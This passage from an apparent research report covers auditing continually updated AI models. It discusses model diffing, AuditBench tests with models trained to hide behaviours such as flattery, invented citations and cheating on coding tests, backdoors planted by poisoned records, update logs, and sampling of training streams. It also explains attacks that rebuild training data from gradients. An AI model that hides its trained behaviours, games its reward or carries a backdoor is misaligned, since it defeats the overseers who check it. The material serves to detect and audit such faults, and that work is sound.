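Investigators can also ask what changed in the model, without trying to identify the data directly. Comparing two checkpoints for this purpose is called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the old and new versions of a model the same 10,000 random web texts. They recorded the activations h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over all the texts:

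δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

This method is called the Activation Difference Lens. The web texts were unrelated to the training data, but when Minder and colleagues translated δ into the words it made more likely, many of those words came from the subject of the training. They also added a multiple of δ to the new model's activations as it wrote. With δ added, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about a method for baking cakes.

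OpenAI's GPT-5 investigated 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, most of them trained on a single narrow subject. When it had the method's results and could put five questions to both versions of a model, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without those results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and even with the method's results, GPT-5 earned a high grade for them on only 30% of the models.

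One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The investigator identified cats from δ without asking the model any questions. In this case, the comparison revealed more than an auditor could have learned by reading the training data.

The signal depends on the training data being uniform. If every example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues found that adding one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of training data already weakened the signal considerably. With equal parts, the investigator's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

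Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with diluted data. They compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of web texts, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, then count which tokens appear on the most lists. This can pick up a word that has become more likely but is still so unlikely that it never appears in an answer. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution they tried, up to two parts of ordinary text to one part of training documents. That comparison covered only one subject, baking, and versions of one small model with 1.7 billion weights.

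They also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer and was then trained to hide them. One was that graders like recipes to include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. "Chocolate" was among the top words, and the list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of web text affected the list. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which were linked to a belief about answers in Spanish.

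Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs when they matched words to them. An investigator who saw only "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) would know which subjects to ask about, but would still have to find out what the model believed about them.

A related tool, the crosscoder, is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. The models have nearly everything in common, so crosscoders tend to use up their features on what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the features for differences and trains them to predict how the activations changed. For all ten models tested, this method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened, while the best earlier version found one for six.

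Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model, and no feature stood out. By default, they included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder if they had it, but they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

Looking inside the model may be unnecessary. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a language model describes how each pair of answers differs. Grouping similar descriptions then gives a short list of differences. This method worked about as well as a more complicated one based on a sparse autoencoder.

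Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model. Both methods showed that the preview version used tables more often than the stable one, and a count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. This test is closer to an ordinary product update than the other tests, which used artificial models. But the finding does not identify the cause of the difference. Users may have liked tables, or Google may have changed a reward or written new example answers.

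Both methods missed a planted tendency to assume the user was a woman, because the model's answers to those prompts never showed it. Kempf and colleagues say the methods are not yet tested well enough to serve as safety audits on their own.

### How often investigators find a planted behaviour

A clue from one of these tools is useful only if an investigator can draw the right conclusion from it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit to it.

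The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation and usually had one other tool, but none of the tools compared the model with the original Llama. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which wrote openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

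The success rate depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that examine activations helped somewhat on the easiest models, but they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average for models with the stronger training.

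Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. When a sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming for a model that cheated on coding tests, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator would probably do better with the same tools.

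In one case, a model's output revealed something about its training data. The model had learned to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the investigator's tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated employees of different companies, and found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two models. An investigator could use the same method on a model trained on live conversations, though the invented users would be evidence of a pattern in the data, not copies of real people.

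### Thousands of small, mixed updates

None of these experiments followed a large model through thousands of updates on mixed data from its users. The results suggest that investigators would have a reasonable chance of finding a change if many records pushed the model in the same direction. If users generally reward flattery, for example, the effect builds up with each update, and comparing checkpoints a month apart may reveal it even if neighbouring checkpoints look almost the same.

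Rare records are likely to be harder to recover. Even in the hardest comparison between Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens, a third of the training data was about baking. One of Cursor's Tab checkpoints could in principle draw on 25 million requests, so an attacker who supplied 250 of them would contribute only 0.001% of the data. If those requests planted a backdoor, investigators would probably also have to guess its trigger phrase before they could see any difference.

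Reinforcement learning makes it harder still to infer what users did. Suppose that a model can either show a suggestion or hide it, and gives each option a probability of one half. Any small change that makes one option more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount, so

∇log π(show) = −∇log π(hide)

A reward of 1 for showing the suggestion therefore produces exactly the same update as a reward of −1 for hiding it. Someone with the checkpoints from before and after the update could tell that the model had become more likely to show suggestions, but not whether users had accepted a suggestion that appeared or had been annoyed when one didn't.

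Changes can also cancel out. If the one-number model is at 2.5, a record of 4.5 moves it to 3.5, and a record of 1.5 then moves it back to 2.5. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would show no change, although the model behaved differently in between. An operator that updates its model every few hours could keep too few checkpoints to notice this.

An operator can test how much investigators would miss in its own system. Before deleting a stream, it could train a private copy of the model on the same data with some known records added, then give investigators the old and new weights and see whether they find the addition. It could repeat this with fewer added records each time to estimate how common something has to be in the stream for investigators to detect it afterwards.

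## What should be logged about each update when its data are deleted?

An operator that deletes its training data can still log every update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists update logs that record what the model learned from its users as one possible response to continual learning. Nobody can yet record that learning directly, because it is spread across the weights, but an operator can record the circumstances of each update and save the resulting model.

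### What goes into the log

| Entry | What an investigator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| The new checkpoint, or the change in the weights | When a behaviour appeared, and how the model behaved on a given day |
| Times of data collection, training and release | Whether the update came before an incident, and which users it reached |
| The checkpoint that produced the outputs in the batch | Whether the model was learning from its own behaviour or an older version's |
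| Data sources and filters | Which products, regions or customers could have supplied the data |
| Number of records used and discarded, by source and reason | Whether one source suddenly grew, or a filter began to remove something new |
| Version of the reward code | Whether the behaviour changed after the scoring did |
| Training settings, software and type of chip | Whether the update was unusually large, and how to repeat it |
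| Random seeds | Which random choices the software made, such as the order of the records |
| Test results | What the operator knew before release |
| Who approved the release, and why | Who was responsible, and what evidence they had |

Apart from the checkpoint, these entries take very little space. At Cursor, counting each checkpoint's discarded examples by reason would probably have shown Composer's broken tool calls becoming more common.

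A version number for the reward code is useful only if the operator also keeps the code and any model the code uses to score answers. Investigators can then test the reward on invented examples. For Composer's other loophole, they could have scored a risky edit and a clarifying question, and seen that asking the question never lowered the model's reward.

Logging which checkpoint produced the outputs will matter more as tasks get longer. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before the user returns. One batch could then contain reactions to outputs from several checkpoints.

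None of these entries describes what the records contained. An operator could also falsify the log when writing it or change it later, so outsiders need a way to detect tampering, such as the hashes discussed below.

### Finding the update by halving

Suppose a model gets a new checkpoint every five hours, as Composer can, or 1,752 a year. By the end of the year, the model has a bad habit it lacked at the start. Investigators first test checkpoint 876, halfway through. If it has the habit, the change happened by then, so they test checkpoint 438 next. Otherwise, they test checkpoint 1,314. Each test halves the number of candidates, and since 2¹¹ is 2,048, about 11 tests are enough to find the checkpoint where the habit began.

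Each test may need many prompts. If the model shows the habit in 5% of its answers, a test with 20 answers will miss it 36% of the time, and after one miss the search continues in the wrong half of the year. With 104 answers per test, the chance of a miss is about 0.5%, and the chance of any miss in 11 tests is at most about 5%. The whole search then takes 1,144 answers, which a language model can generate with little compute.

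Halving works only if the habit stays once it has appeared. Suppose the model has the habit from checkpoint 300 to 500 and again from 1,200 onward. Checkpoint 876 looks clean, so investigators search the second half of the year, arrive at 1,200 and miss the first episode. If the habit lasted for only two weeks in the spring, the first and last checkpoints are both clean, so investigators can't use halving and would have to test at regular intervals instead. Two weeks contain about 67 checkpoints, so testing every 67th one, or 26 in all, would find the episode.

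Halving is less useful when a change is gradual. Suppose the share of flattering answers rises steadily from 2% to 20% over the year. Halving will find the checkpoint where the share passes 10%, but nothing special happened there. If the investigators had set their limit at 11%, they would have found a checkpoint about 97 checkpoints, or 20 days, later. They should instead test perhaps 50 checkpoints spread over the year and plot the results. A steady slope suggests a constant pressure, such as users who reward flattery, while a bend gives them a date to look up in the log.

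Once investigators have a date, they compare the log entries just before and after it. A new version of the reward code is an obvious possible cause. If the sources, filters, counts and code all stayed the same, the cause was probably in the content of the records, and investigators can't identify it from the log.

### What checkpoints cost to keep

Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year would take up about 3,500 terabytes. These numbers are realistic for Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At an assumed price of $10 per terabyte per month, keeping the full year of checkpoints would cost about $35,000 a month. A large AI company can easily afford that, but a small one might not want to pay it.

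A checkpoint that contains only the weights is enough to test the model, but not to continue its training exactly. Many developers use Adam, a refinement of the basic update rule that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that two checkpoints with identical weights can take different next steps if these averages differ. Saving the averages as well, at two bytes each, triples the year's storage to 10.5 petabytes.

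An operator can save space by training a small adapter instead of the whole model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full update has 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 replaces that update with two thin tables that have 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer. If updates to the whole model shrank in the same proportion, each would take up 16 gigabytes, and the year's updates would take up 27 terabytes. But Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, so it would have to change its training method to use adapters. The subliminal learning experiments showed that the method can affect what a model learns.

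The other option is to thin out old checkpoints. An operator could keep every checkpoint for 30 days and one a day after that. After a year, it would have 144 recent checkpoints and 335 older ones, totaling just under 1 petabyte. Investigators could still trace an old change to a particular day, but not to one of the four or five updates made that day. The operator can still keep the small log entries for those updates, as well as the checkpoints from just before and after a change in the reward code.

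### Running an update again

*Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to get measurements that nobody took during training. The developer at first records only basic figures, such as the loss, and saves checkpoints. If investigators later want another measurement, the developer adds a line to the training program to record it, then reruns the program from a nearby checkpoint.

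Their tool, Flor, decides how often to save. If saving a checkpoint takes time M and a round of training takes time C, then saving k checkpoints in n rounds adds kM to a run that would otherwise take nC. Flor keeps

kM < εnC

where ε is the delay that the developer will accept, 6.67% in the main tests. If saving takes one minute and a round takes five, Flor can save after at most one round in three. Without this rule, saving added 91% to the time of one fine-tuning job, because its checkpoints were huge and its rounds were short. Live updates to a large model may have the same problem.

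When a question concerned the model at the end of a round, Flor could replay the run by loading the saved checkpoints and skipping the training. This was between 7 and 1,123 times faster than training again, and it works just as well after the operator has deleted the data. But for a question about something inside a round, such as the gradients, the program has to read every batch again. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) extends the method to many versions of code and data, but an operator still needs the old version of the data to repeat the training on it.

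Even with the data, a second run can produce a different model because of rounding. In the 16-bit format that many chips use, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers near it are 32 apart. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, then 1, gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to −65,504, and the total is 0. Different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip returned 0.0020, and its L40S returned 0.

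*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way around this. The trainer computes with extra digits and rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the differences between chips. Rounding fails when a value lies very close to a rounding boundary. If we round to whole numbers, one chip may get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and an auditor with a different chip copies that decision in close cases.

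This produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step, and the auditor needed only about 20 of the millions of decisions in it. Large models require training spread across many chips, which Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

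Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, removes the need for a rounding log. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. These multiplications make up most of the computation in training. The auditor only has to know which chip the trainer used, so there is good reason to log it. An ordinary processor is far slower than the original chips, so for a large model auditors would probably check selected steps.

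These small differences can substantially change a model's outputs. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported experiments on a language model with 77 million weights. They copied the model partway through training, changed the copy's weights by a nominal 0.00001, and trained both versions on the same batches. After 200 steps, the two versions differed on the most likely next word 35.7% of the time and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Their average loss was almost the same, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed these differences.

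The effect depended heavily on when the versions split. After 1,000 steps, versions that split at a sensitive point in training disagreed on about 27% of next words, while those that split at a stable point disagreed on 1% to 1.5%. In a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, disagreement reached only 2.3%. Training more cautiously at sensitive moments cut disagreement in the small model from 35.7% to 0.83%, but the model also learned less well. These experiments covered only initial training, and live reinforcement learning may behave differently.

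Another result may matter more to investigators who don't have the data. In a variant of the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the larger model on different streams of text. After 1,000 steps, the copies disagreed on 8.7% of next words, compared with at most 1.9% when copies were trained on the same text from slightly different starting states. An operator that deleted its stream therefore can't expect to get the same model back by replaying an update with similar data.

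An update can be repeated exactly only while its data are kept. If an operator keeps data for a week, an auditor could choose a few updates from that week, repeat them, and record in the log whether the results matched the originals.

### Why stored gradients can give the data away

Keeping the gradients of deleted records would let researchers calculate each record's influence later, but anyone who obtains the gradients may be able to reconstruct the records.

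Take a simple layer, whose gradient for one example is every input multiplied by every error signal. If the inputs are 2 and 5 and the error signals are 3 and −1, the gradient is

| | Error signal 3 | Error signal −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Input 5 | 15 | −5 |

Both columns are in the ratio 2 to 5, so the inputs can be recovered from the table alone, up to a common factor. Many layers also add a constant to each output, and the gradient for that constant is the error signal, here 3. Dividing 6 and 15 by 3 gives the exact inputs, 2 and 5.

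With several words in the batch, the gradient is a sum of such tables, and each column is a mixture of the lists of numbers that represent the words. An attacker can check which words in the model's vocabulary could have been part of the mixture, but this becomes harder as the batch grows. If each word is a list of 4,096 numbers, a batch with about 4,096 sufficiently different entries is enough to prevent the attacker from ruling out any word this way.

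Recent attacks work on larger batches than earlier ones did. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) reconstructed film reviews from the average gradient of a batch of 16, using a model with 6 billion weights. Their method scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the original sequence of words, compared with 32 for the best earlier method. It also recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 and from updates that combined several training steps.

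Adding noise to the gradient or storing less of it does not reliably prevent someone from reconstructing the deleted data. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) added noise of the kind used for differential privacy and still scored above 70 out of 100 for recovered words at moderate noise levels. Storing only an adapter's gradients can also leak the data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly from the gradients of one common type of adapter. Their attack does not directly apply to LoRA, but *MineGrad* (2026) describes one that does and still works at rank 4. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images from LoRA updates, and one of its attacks improved when the update covered more training steps.

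Some evidence also suggests that the danger can be exaggerated. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested attacks on modern image models and judged it improbable that training images could be reconstructed in realistic set-ups, even when an update was computed from a single image. They did not consider attackers who have a second model trained on similar pictures, and they say their conclusion may not apply to other kinds of data. Text may be easier to reconstruct, because an attacker has a finite list of words to try.

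Valadi and colleagues also describe how the uncertainty affected a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights from each provider might contain sensitive information that someone could extract. The project was not extended, though the authority has since become more favourable to federated learning.

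Storing weight differences instead of gradients does not remove the problem, and anyone with two neighbouring checkpoints can calculate the difference. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing training data from such a difference, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the loss. Morris and colleagues used a similar method to find useful substitutes for a model's fine-tuning data.

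Each of Composer's cycles draws on billions of tokens, far more than any of these attacks has handled, which offers some protection. It is therefore safest to store one combined change for each checkpoint rather than a gradient for each record or user. An operator should still restrict access to old checkpoints as it would to personal data, because nobody knows how far the attacks will improve.

### Going back, and limits on drift

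If an update causes harm, the operator can use the log to choose a checkpoint from before the change and put it back into service. The operator also has to correct the reward or filter that caused the fault, or the model may learn the fault again. If the log links each conversation to a checkpoint, the operator can warn the customers who received bad code from the faulty model.

Going back also discards everything useful that the model has learned since. Subtracting only the faulty update would not undo its full effect, because later updates depend on it. For example, the model with a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record. A faulty record of 8 moves it to 4, and a good record of 4 then leaves it at 4. Subtracting the first change gives 0, but a model trained only on the good record would be at 2. To remove the full effect of the faulty update, the operator would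 have to repeat all the later training, for which it no longer has the data.

A drift limit is meant to catch problems earlier. The operator keeps the last checkpoint that evaluators fully tested, compares each new checkpoint with it, and stops releasing updates when the difference exceeds an agreed amount. Each new checkpoint has to be compared with the tested one, not just the previous one, because small changes can add up. Suppose each update lowers the share of harmful requests the model refuses by 0.1 percentage points. A routine check would miss a change that small, but after 144 updates over 30 days, the share would have fallen by over 14 points.

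It is less clear what to measure. The distance between the weights before and after an update is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that a tiny change in the weights could lead to very different answers later. Average loss is also a poor guide, because it barely moved in their experiments. It is better to give the checkpoints from before and after the update the same few thousand prompts and measure how often their answers differ, with separate limits for important behaviours such as refusals. This would still miss a backdoor whose trigger phrase is not among the prompts.

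The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking the model's internal mechanisms too. If researchers had identified, say, 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, the operator could check them after every update and might see them weaken before the model's answers changed. The initiative accepts that current tools are not ready for this, since most are designed for models that stay the same.

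### A separate model for each customer

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If 1,000 organisations each had their own version with the same five-hour cycle, they would produce about 1.75 million checkpoints a year. Full copies would take up 3,500 petabytes, so the operator would almost certainly have to use adapters. Adapters of 16 gigabytes each would still take up about 27 petabytes.

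Investigators would also have to find out whether a fault came from the shared model or from one customer's adapter. They could run the shared model without the adapter, then try the adapter with an older version of the shared model. Some faults may appear only when particular versions of the two are combined, so the log has to record which versions were running together when the fault occurred.

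Testing every version thoroughly would be impractical, so the operator would probably run a short set of tests on all of them and a full evaluation on those that had drifted furthest. Each update would also draw on far fewer records. A small company might supply only a few dozen conversations in five hours, which is within the range of the reconstruction attacks, so the log would reveal the most about the customers with the least data.

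## Can a sample of the stream stand in for the whole?

An update log can show investigators when a model changed, but not what was in the data that changed it. An operator that doesn't want to keep every record could keep a small random sample. It has to choose the sample as records arrive, because it can't go back to a record it has deleted, and it usually doesn't know how many will come.

### Drawing a fair sample

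Reservoir sampling draws a random sample of fixed size from a stream in one pass, without knowing the total number of records. The operator stores the first k records in a reservoir, then admits record number n with probability k/n. Each newly admitted record replaces one of the k already held, chosen at random. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), credits the basic algorithm to Alan Waterman and shows that any method that samples under these conditions must be some form of reservoir sampling.

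Suppose the reservoir holds two records and four arrive, A, B, C and D. A and B go straight in. C gets in with probability 2/3 and is equally likely to replace A or B, so A stays with probability 2/3. D gets in with probability 2/4, and each record already in the reservoir stays with probability 3/4. A therefore stays to the end with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for B and C, and D's chance is also 1/2.

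The argument for any number of records works by induction. Suppose that after n − 1 records, each of them is in the reservoir with probability k/(n − 1). This is true at the start, when n − 1 equals k and every record is in. Record n gets in with probability k/n and replaces any particular record with probability k/n × 1/k = 1/n. A record already in the reservoir therefore stays with probability (n − 1)/n, and its overall chance becomes

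k/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = k/n

This is also the new record's chance, so the first record of the day and the last are equally likely to remain.

A reservoir of 250,000 requests would hold 1% of the 25 million that could feed one of Cursor's Tab checkpoints. After a year, the same reservoir would hold fewer than two of every million requests. An operator should therefore start a new reservoir for each checkpoint or each day, or keep each record with a fixed probability and accept that the sample will vary in size.

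### What a sample catches

Suppose the operator keeps each record with probability p, and m of the records are harmful. The chance of missing one of them is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. For that number, the chances are as follows.

| Share of records kept | Average number of poisoned documents kept | Chance of keeping at least one | Chance of keeping five or more |
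|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | 11% |
| 3.6% | 9 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 10% | 25 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

A 1% sample would probably contain at least one poisoned document, but a reviewer might dismiss a single odd document as an accident, while five with the same strange phrase would suggest a pattern. The reviewer would also have to notice two or three documents among perhaps 250,000. Once someone has discovered the trigger phrase, even one match in the sample may give investigators a date and an account, but they still couldn't find the other poisoned documents or retrain the model without them.

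A stream can contain many harmful records even if a random sample contains none. If investigators check s random records and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that harmful records make up less than about 3/s of the stream. After 10,000 clean records the limit is 0.03%, so a stream of 25 million could still contain up to about 7,500 harmful records.

Random samples are much better for estimating proportions. If a share q of the stream has some property, the estimate from s records has a typical error of

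√(q(1 − q)/s)

If 3% of conversations are in Portuguese, the share in a sample of 10,000 will usually fall between 2.7% and 3.3%. The size of the stream hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so an auditor learns about as much from 10,000 records whether the stream holds a million conversations or a billion.

A sample could also have helped detect ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", which OpenAI found had become 175% more common after GPT-5.1 launched. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 had contained the word before the launch. Samples of 100,000 answers from before and after would then have contained about 100 and 275 mentions, too large a difference to be chance. Nobody would have had to decide beforehand to track the word. Samples of 1,000 would have contained about one and three mentions, a difference that could easily be chance.

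### Keeping more of what may matter

An operator can divide the stream into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. Suppose speakers of one language send 5,000 of the 25 million requests. A 1% sample would contain about 50 of these, too few to study those speakers' problems in detail, so the operator might keep 1,000 instead.

If the operator samples some groups at higher rates than others, investigators have to correct for the difference. Suppose 99% of requests come from a large group and 1% from a small one, and the operator keeps 500 from each. If 5% of the large group's requests and 20% of the small group's contain some fault, a simple average over the sample gives 12.5%, but the true figure for the whole stream is 5.15%. To correct the estimate, investigators weight each record by one divided by its chance of selection, so the operator has to log those chances.

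The operator should also sample a separate stratum of records that never reach training, such as the broken tool calls that Cursor discarded.

A developer can also sample users and keep all of their records, instead of sampling single records. If an attacker sends all 250 poisoned documents from one account, a 1% sample of users has only a 1% chance of including that account, but if it does, investigators get all 250. They would also see how each selected user's behaviour changed over time, which matters if a model is slowly learning to give way to people who argue with its refusals.

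Another option is to keep records with a large loss or gradient more often, since these change the model most in a single step. Suppose the operator normally keeps 1% of records and raises that rate in proportion to the size of the gradient. If the poisoned documents had gradients ten times the usual size, the operator would keep about 25 of them. But a large loss may also come from a typing mistake or an uncommon language, and an attacker can make harmful records look ordinary.

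### A buffer that freezes

An operator could also keep the whole stream for a short time, deleting the oldest records as new ones arrive, and stop deleting if an alarm goes off. If each of Tab's 400 million daily requests took up 10 kilobytes, 30 days of them would fill 120 terabytes, which would cost about $1,200 a month to store at $10 per terabyte. Deciding what should set off the alarm and how long to keep records may be harder than paying for storage. Vehicle regulators have worked on both problems for two decades.

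A car's event data recorder continuously overwrites a small temporary memory and saves its contents when it detects a crash. The 2023 edition of *Event Data Recorders*, the rules set by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, defines the trigger as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. That is about 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity, more than an ordinary car can reach by braking. An airbag deployment also triggers a save. The recorder keeps speed, accelerator and brake use from the previous five seconds, read twice a second, and more frequent readings from the crash itself. If an airbag deployed, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. Otherwise, the manufacturer may let data from a later event replace them.

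The regulator had proposed eight seconds but settled on five after public comments, partly to avoid overloading the recorder's processor and losing data. Researchers at Virginia Tech later tested whether five seconds was enough, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) reports their results. The recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of those where a car left the road. Using recordings of everyday driving, the researchers estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases, and that 12.3 seconds would be enough for rear-end and road-departure crashes alone.

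NHTSA adopted the 20-second window in December 2024, with ten readings a second. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and more backup power, since a crash can cut off the battery before the recorder finishes saving. A safety group replied that the change needed little extra memory and no substantial redesign. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets out the resulting delay. A quarter of each manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with exceptions for small manufacturers.

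Even 20 seconds is too short to capture some causes of a collision. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* would save drowsiness warnings from the ten minutes before a collision and distraction warnings from the four minutes before. Warnings take up far less space than detailed sensor readings, so a recorder can keep a longer history of warnings.

Rules for automated driving combine a simple log with detailed recordings. In June 2026, UN News (2026) reported the adoption of global regulations that require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes such a system as logging the time of events, such as the automated driver switching on or off, and recording detailed sensor data around triggers such as collisions. A correction to the draft regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds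 before a trigger to seven seconds after.

According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, these records help investigators determine whether a person or the system was in control and whether the system followed the right emergency procedure. They don't show how the driving software learned to make a mistake. If nobody kept the footage it learned from, investigators could see the car fail to brake for a cyclist without knowing what in the software's training was responsible.

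The trigger can also miss a serious event. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact alone slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, well below the American threshold. A trigger can be too sensitive as well. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers, complain that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and sets off the trigger too easily for storing data over several months.

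An operator of a learning model faces the same choice. It could freeze its buffer when complaints rise sharply, a filter starts to discard more records, or the model crosses a drift limit. The operator will keep nearly everything if false alarms are frequent, and will lose the relevant data before the alarm if the window is too short. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days but needed months to trace the goblin habit. Operators could follow Virginia Tech's approach by measuring the time between the data's arrival and the discovery of each past fault, then choosing a window that would have covered most of them.

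### Evidence from replay buffers

Continual learning researchers have compared ways of choosing a small set of records, but their aim is to counter catastrophic forgetting by keeping old examples in a replay buffer. They judge each selection rule by how well the model still performs earlier tasks.

*Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) tested a reservoir of 300 examples on streams of handwritten digits in which some tasks had far fewer examples than others. The model did very badly on the rare tasks. Choosing examples by their gradients made the stored set more varied and improved average accuracy by up to 15%. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports a version of this experiment in which accuracy with the reservoir ranged from 63.7% to 76.6% over five streams.

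A small reservoir can be unbalanced even when the stream is balanced. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) illustrates its methods with a buffer of 12 items, meant to hold two from each class. If a long stream contains six classes in equal numbers, a plain reservoir of that size will miss at least one class about 56% of the time. Balancing the reservoir by class fixes this, but *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) points out that it doesn't correct other kinds of imbalance. For example, a buffer with equal numbers of each handwritten digit could still contain very few written by left-handed people.

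*Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) argues that reservoirs in practice favour examples from earlier tasks. This conflicts with Vitter's result that every record has an equal chance of being in the sample. Later records are less likely to enter the reservoir, but earlier ones have had to survive more replacements, and the two effects cancel exactly. The paper's sounder criticism is that reservoir sampling does not distinguish informative records from redundant ones.

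Redundant records waste space in a replay buffer, but investigators may need them. If an attacker sends 250 nearly identical documents, a rule that favours variety may keep only one, losing the repetition that would have revealed the attack. An operator that uses such a rule should at least count the near-copies it drops.

Selection by loss has a similar drawback. *Rethinking Experience Replay* describes a reservoir that tends to replace examples the model already handles well. The reservoir stores each example's loss and updates that value whenever the example comes up again in training. This makes sense for training, but once a model has learned a backdoor, the poisoned examples have a low loss and become the most likely to be replaced. If the sample is meant for an investigation, the operator should select records by their loss when they first arrived.

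The replay experiments give good reason to sample rare groups separately, but they are weak evidence about which records would best explain a fault. To find that out, researchers would have to plant faults in a stream and see how often investigators could trace them from each kind of sample.

### Who draws the sample

A developer that draws its own sample can make the stream look better than it was. With 250 poisoned documents in the stream, a 1% sample has about an 8% chance of containing none. A developer that keeps redrawing will get a clean sample after about 12 attempts on average, without any fault in the sampling program. It could also filter out embarrassing records before sampling, or put them in a stratum that is sampled at a very low rate.

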